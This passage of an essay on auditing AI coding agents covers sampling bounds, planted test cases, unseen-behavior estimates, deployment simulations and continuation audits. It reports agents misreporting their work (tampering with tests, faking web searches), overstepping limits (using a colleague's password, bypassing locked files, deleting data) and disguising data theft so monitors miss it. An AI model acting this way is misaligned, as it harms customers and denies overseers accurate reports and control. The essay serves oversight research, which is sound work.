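| Kinds of behavior | About 4 percent of archived episodes are of kinds that no reader has seen | Readers recognize a new kind when they read it | The same, including tool results |
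| Situations the agent could meet | In these scenarios, the agent misbehaved in 3 of 100 trials | The scenarios are realistic, and the agent doesn't treat them as tests | The exact version of the agent, and real requests to start from |
| Future use | If use stays similar, the rate will probably be within a factor of five of the forecast | A faithful simulation and an unchanged agent | The new version, recent records of use, and later the true rates |

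### When readers miss some cases

The rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* after *n* clean readings, assumes that readers notice every case. Suppose that nobody finds an unauthorized deletion of customer data in the 300 random transcripts, but that readers notice only a share *s* of such deletions. If the true rate is *p*, each reading has a probability of *ps* of turning up a deletion. All *n* readings are clean with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5 percent gives

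$$p_u = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

With 300 readings and *s* = 0.8, the bound is 3/240, or 1.25 percent, because missing a fifth of the deletions is equivalent to doing only 240 perfect readings. Up to 1,250 of the 100,000 episodes could contain a deletion, compared with about 1,000 if readers noticed every deletion. If they noticed only one in ten, the bound would be 10 percent.

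The sensitivity in this formula is an average over the deletions the agent really committed, and the auditor has no list of those. One way to estimate it is to have a colleague insert deletions into clean transcripts and mix these with the others. The auditor then counts how many of the inserted deletions the readers find. The readers shouldn't know how many were inserted or what they look like.

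Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes a pipeline that does this on a large scale to test monitors. It collects real coding-agent transcripts from production use and public datasets, then inserts failures from a library of more than 40 types. Some of these failures have happened in practice, while others, such as an agent scheming against its users, are theoretical concerns. Apollo can check the labels with far more computing than would be practical for a monitor in daily use, but still calls them approximate.

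Suppose the readers find 32 of 40 planted deletions, a sensitivity of 80 percent with a 95 percent interval from 64 to 91 percent. To account for this uncertainty, the auditor can split the 5 percent risk of error evenly between the sensitivity estimate and the sample. The sample alone then gives a bound of 1.22 percent, and dividing by 0.64, the lower end of the interval, raises it to 1.9 percent. If the readers found 320 of 400, the bound would be 1.6 percent. Reading the 40 extra transcripts takes about 20 hours and reading 400 would take 200, so few auditors will plant many more than 40.

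The result also depends on which deletions the colleague plants. Perhaps the readers found 19 of 20 obvious ones, where the agent typed a command to erase a table, but only 13 of 20 that were buried in a long script. If all the agent's real deletions were buried in long scripts, the sensitivity would be closer to 65 percent. Planting mostly difficult cases is therefore more cautious.

A planted case can also be too easy. If the transcript later shows the agent reading from the table it supposedly erased, a reader may notice the contradiction rather than the deletion. Restoring the environment and letting the agent continue from the inserted action avoids this. Even then, the test measures how well readers find the deletions a colleague thought of, and an agent may hide its actions in ways the colleague didn't imagine.

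### Estimating how much of the archive is of an unseen kind

An auditor can't plant a kind of behavior that nobody has thought of. But the random sample gives some indication of how common such kinds are, because if new kinds keep appearing in it, it has probably missed others.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate based on this idea while breaking codes in the Second World War. The auditor assigns each of the *n* episodes to a kind and counts *N*₁, the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. The estimated share of the archive that belongs to unseen kinds is

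$$\hat{U} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 12 kinds of episode each appeared exactly once in 300 transcripts, the estimated share of episodes of unseen kinds is 12/300, or 4 percent. If the auditor shuffles the 300 transcripts, the last one is of a kind absent from the other 299 only if it is one of those 12, which has a chance of 12 in 300. The next randomly chosen transcript has almost the same chance of being a new kind.

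The algebra is short. If kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the archive, the expected values of the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

where *U* is the true unseen share. They differ by a single factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ, which is close to 1 for any kind rare enough to miss.

Twelve is a small count, so the estimate is rough. If another five kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the error at about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a range of 1 to 7 percent. The estimate also doesn't give the number of unseen kinds. Four thousand episodes could contain 40 kinds with 100 episodes each, or 4,000 kinds with one each.

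Most of the unseen kinds of episode may be harmless, such as repairs in an unusual programming language. An auditor who cares about misconduct can treat all honest episodes as a single kind and count only kinds of misconduct. If two kinds of misconduct each appeared exactly once, about 0.7 percent of episodes contain misconduct of an unseen kind. The auditor should decide how finely to divide the kinds before counting, because finer divisions raise the estimate by producing more kinds that appear only once.

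If readers miss a fifth of the unusual cases at random, the auditor can divide the estimate by 0.8, which raises it from 4 percent to 5. The auditor can't correct for concealment this way. Suppose that in 5,000 episodes the agent copies customers' data and disguises the copying as a routine backup. About 15 of these episodes would be in the sample, and readers would count all 15 as backups, a kind they had already seen many times. *N*₁ would stay at 12 and the estimate at 4 percent, just as if the agent had disguised nothing. Reading more transcripts wouldn't help unless a reader recognized the disguise.

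### Forecasting rare behavior from the riskiest requests

These estimates describe only the archive. If customers send the agent a million new requests, some may be riskier than any in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much riskier.

Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each request will make the model misbehave. This gives much more information than counting failures, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing misbehavior would usually look clean in a single run. The highest probability in a batch tends to rise with the size of the batch, and they found the rise regular enough to extrapolate. They reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

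The extrapolation assumes that, among the riskiest requests, the share with −ln *p* below some value *y* is proportional to a power of *y*:

$$\Pr(-\ln p < y) \propto y^{c}$$

In a simplified version of the calculation, an auditor tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest has a probability *p* of 1 in 10,000 of leading the agent to copy a password, so −ln *p* is 9.2. The tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in a million, so −ln *p* is 13.8, which is 1.5 times as large. If −ln *p* for the riskiest request keeps falling by that factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold, it will be 9.2/1.5³ = 2.7 for the riskiest of a million requests. That is a probability of 6.5 percent, so someone who repeated that request 20 times would probably see the agent copy the password.

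Small errors grow quickly when extrapolating this far. If each step divided −ln *p* by 1.4, the answer would be 3.5 percent, and if by 1.6, about 10.5 percent. Fitting the line to more than two requests helps, but the auditor still assumes that the pattern holds beyond the data. The auditor also assumes that new requests resemble the tested ones, which fails if an attacker adapts to the agent's weaknesses or a customer gives it a new tool.

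Such small probabilities are hard to measure in practice. An auditor can calculate the probability of one exact piece of text, such as a particular upload command, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. This requires access to these probabilities, which companies don't always give. The calculation also covers only that text, while an agent can copy a password in thousands of ways over many steps. Estimating a probability of 1 in a million by rerunning the agent would take millions of runs for a single request.

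### Simulating a release

Before replacing the coding agent, the company may want to know how often the new version will misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes how OpenAI now estimates this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies, and the share with a given fault is the forecast.

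In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four ChatGPT model releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the procedure after the model's release. Across the releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

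For misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, drawn from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved, did so in 7. But the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. Its estimate was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially. A simulation is therefore most useful when a new version behaves differently, which is also when customers most need a warning.

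The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For now, an auditor who forecasts 50 password copies per 100,000 episodes should expect a true figure between 10 and 250, though 1,000 is possible.

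In a retrospective test, the simulation would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. The simulation rarely looks like a test to the model, so test awareness should distort its results less than those of ordinary tests. When asked to classify records of its own behavior, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conversations from ordinary tests.

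A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because each step depends on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions from their coworkers and had a language model invent the tools' responses. They gave the model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without this help and 49.5 percent of the time with it, about the same as guessing.

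Because outside auditors rarely have a company's recent conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as companies usually do with outsiders, raised the error for deceptive and similar behavior from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though that difference could be due to chance. These results are encouraging for auditors of chatbots, but nobody has shown that old public records work as well for agents.

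The method is unlikely to catch the rarest failures. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools its predecessor lacked. The main experiments simulated only one reply per conversation and excluded business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files.

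### Putting the agent in a new situation

If no customer has yet given the agent a live database, the auditor has to create that situation. A common tool for this is Petri, in which a language model acts as the auditor by inventing a scenario, writing the user's messages and making up the tools' responses. A judge scores the tested model's behavior from 1 to 10.

The score depends heavily on what material the auditing model is given. In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested four pairings of an auditing model with a coding agent (*Audit tools of the trade*). They gave the auditing model either no extra material, a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the agent's performance on a related benchmark. They ran about 20 audits for each combination and looked at three behaviors: following harmful instructions, giving in to a user who wants a bad code change, and cheating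 on impossible coding tasks.

The codebase nearly eliminated cheating. The average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, while the other two were already near the minimum. The transcripts raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors.

Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditing model only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The model therefore seems to have benefited mainly from a description of how to tempt an agent into cheating, rather than from learning the agent's weaknesses from the transcripts. In a differently worded version of the test, the transcripts no longer produced an increase, though the codebase still lowered the score in three of the four pairings.

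The agents were the same throughout, so a low score can mean the auditing model failed to create a tempting situation. In the two pairings where scores fell, the codebase had also made the cheating scenarios more realistic. Either the agents cheat less in realistic settings, or the codebase kept the auditing model from inventing stronger temptations, and the experiment doesn't show which. An auditor using such a tool should try several kinds of context and report all the results. Running the tool on an agent with a known bad habit would also help, because it would test the auditing model much as planted cases test a reader.

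*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from real coding sessions instead of an invented scenario. A language model picks a natural point to cut a recorded session. The auditing model then plays the user and the tools for up to three exchanges, steering the session toward a chosen situation. Judges see the whole session but score only what the agent did after the cut.

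Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 public sessions, three agents and three situations. In one situation, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent must edit is locked. In the third, the user asks questions but never requests a change.

A judge found the continuations about as realistic as the real sessions they came from. It compared sessions in pairs with a separate set of real ones and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked continuations 42 percent of the time, the sessions they came from 43 percent of the time, and scenarios that Petri built from scratch 29 percent of the time. In five of the 900 audits, an agent considered whether the situation was artificial, but no agent said outright that it was being tested. The realism comparison was small, though, because all its continuations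 came from ten sessions.

The agents went beyond their instructions in 1 to 94 percent of audits, depending mostly on the situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use the colleague's password, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around the locked file, and Kimi K3 to make changes when the user had only asked questions. After Lim and Neo added a written rule against bypassing file protections, Kimi K3 still bypassed them, but the other two stopped. The differences between agents are less certain for password use, the rarest behavior. The agents used the password in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, and the 95 percent confidence interval for 6 in 100 is 2.2 to 12.6 percent.

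None of these rates predicts how often the agent will do the same in ordinary use, because the auditing model arranged the temptation every time. If an agent takes a colleague's password in 6 percent of such situations, and the situation arises in one episode in 1,000, the agent will take a password in about six of every 100,000 episodes. The auditor can use the archive to estimate how often the situation arises, unless the situation involves something new, such as the live database. In that case, the auditor can report only what the agent did in the scenarios.

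### What auditors ask for and what they get

To report a clean result from 300 transcripts, an auditor needs only the archive and a way to check that it is complete. Testing the agent in new situations requires access to the agent, and checking a forecast requires the company's records from after release. The contract determines what the auditor can access, and therefore how many of the four statements the auditor can make.

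In October 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposed that developers work with METR on three subjects: their internal incidents, including whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse; whether agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. METR also wants outside experts to be able to analyze training data when investigating a serious incident, The Decoder reported.

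Apollo Research's monika_j and Hobbhahn want to start by testing a narrower claim, that monitors cover all internal use of agents. A single unmonitored setting would disprove it. But confirming it requires a complete list of settings, and an outsider has to be able to look for settings the company forgot.

Auditors' access has ranged from very little to almost everything. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Reviewers with this kind of access can find weak arguments in a report but can't discover an incident that the report omits. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier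 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement between these extremes. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff have access to a handful of OpenAI's models, the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. It pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how far its conclusions apply.

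The pilot includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prohibits Transluce from publishing results about such models. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version will therefore cover less than the assessment, and a good result for the released models shouldn't reassure anyone about the internal ones.

Anthropic has gone further on access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that evaluators could understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely and state where it had relied on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR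 had found most informative.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the missing parts. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined, saying the parts could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify. So even an auditor who has seen nearly everything may have to ask readers to trust conclusions they can't check.

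Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. This is a serious objection to certifying that an agent is safe. It applies much less to a bound on how often the coding agent tampered with tests last spring, because that requires only a complete archive, a random sample and readers whose accuracy is known. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by making claims like this bound and publishing the evidence for them.

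Official requirements are arriving before the methods are settled. The December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors comes from a pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording does not specify what the auditors may see or publish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring someone on terms as narrow as those for the review of its risk report.

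### A coverage statement for the coding agent

A customer reading the audit should be able to tell which episodes each conclusion applies to and what would make it wrong. For the coding agent, the auditor could write something like this:

> This audit covers 100,000 recorded episodes of one version of the agent, from March 1 to August 31. The company chose the dates and supplied the transcripts. It could remove confidential information from this statement and removed none. The auditors looked for transcripts of 500 code changes chosen at random from customers' own records and found 460, so about 8,700 episodes are probably missing from the archive. More may be missing from both sets of records, and the findings below do not apply to any missing episodes. In 300 archived episodes drawn at random, readers found 12 in which the agent altered a test to hide faulty code. With 95 percent confidence,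 tampering that readers can recognize occurred in 2.1 to 6.9 percent of archived episodes. Readers found no unauthorized deletion of customer data in the same sample, and they found 32 of 40 deletions planted to test them. If real deletions are no harder to notice, they occurred in at most 1.9 percent of archived episodes, or about 1,900, with 95 percent confidence. Twelve kinds of behavior appeared only once in the sample, which suggests that about 4 percent of archived episodes are of kinds the readers did not see. This estimate does not include behavior that the agent disguised as something ordinary. A text search of the whole archive, followed by human checks, found 46 episodes in which the agent sent a customer's password to an outside server. The true number may be higher, because the search cannot recognize a password that the agent encoded or split up. No customer gave the agent access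 to a live database during this period. In 100 simulated continuations of real sessions, the agent changed such a database without permission in three, but this does not estimate how often it would happen in use. The auditors make no forecast for later versions. Customers should not rely on these findings after the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, or if they use the agent for work unlike that in the archive.
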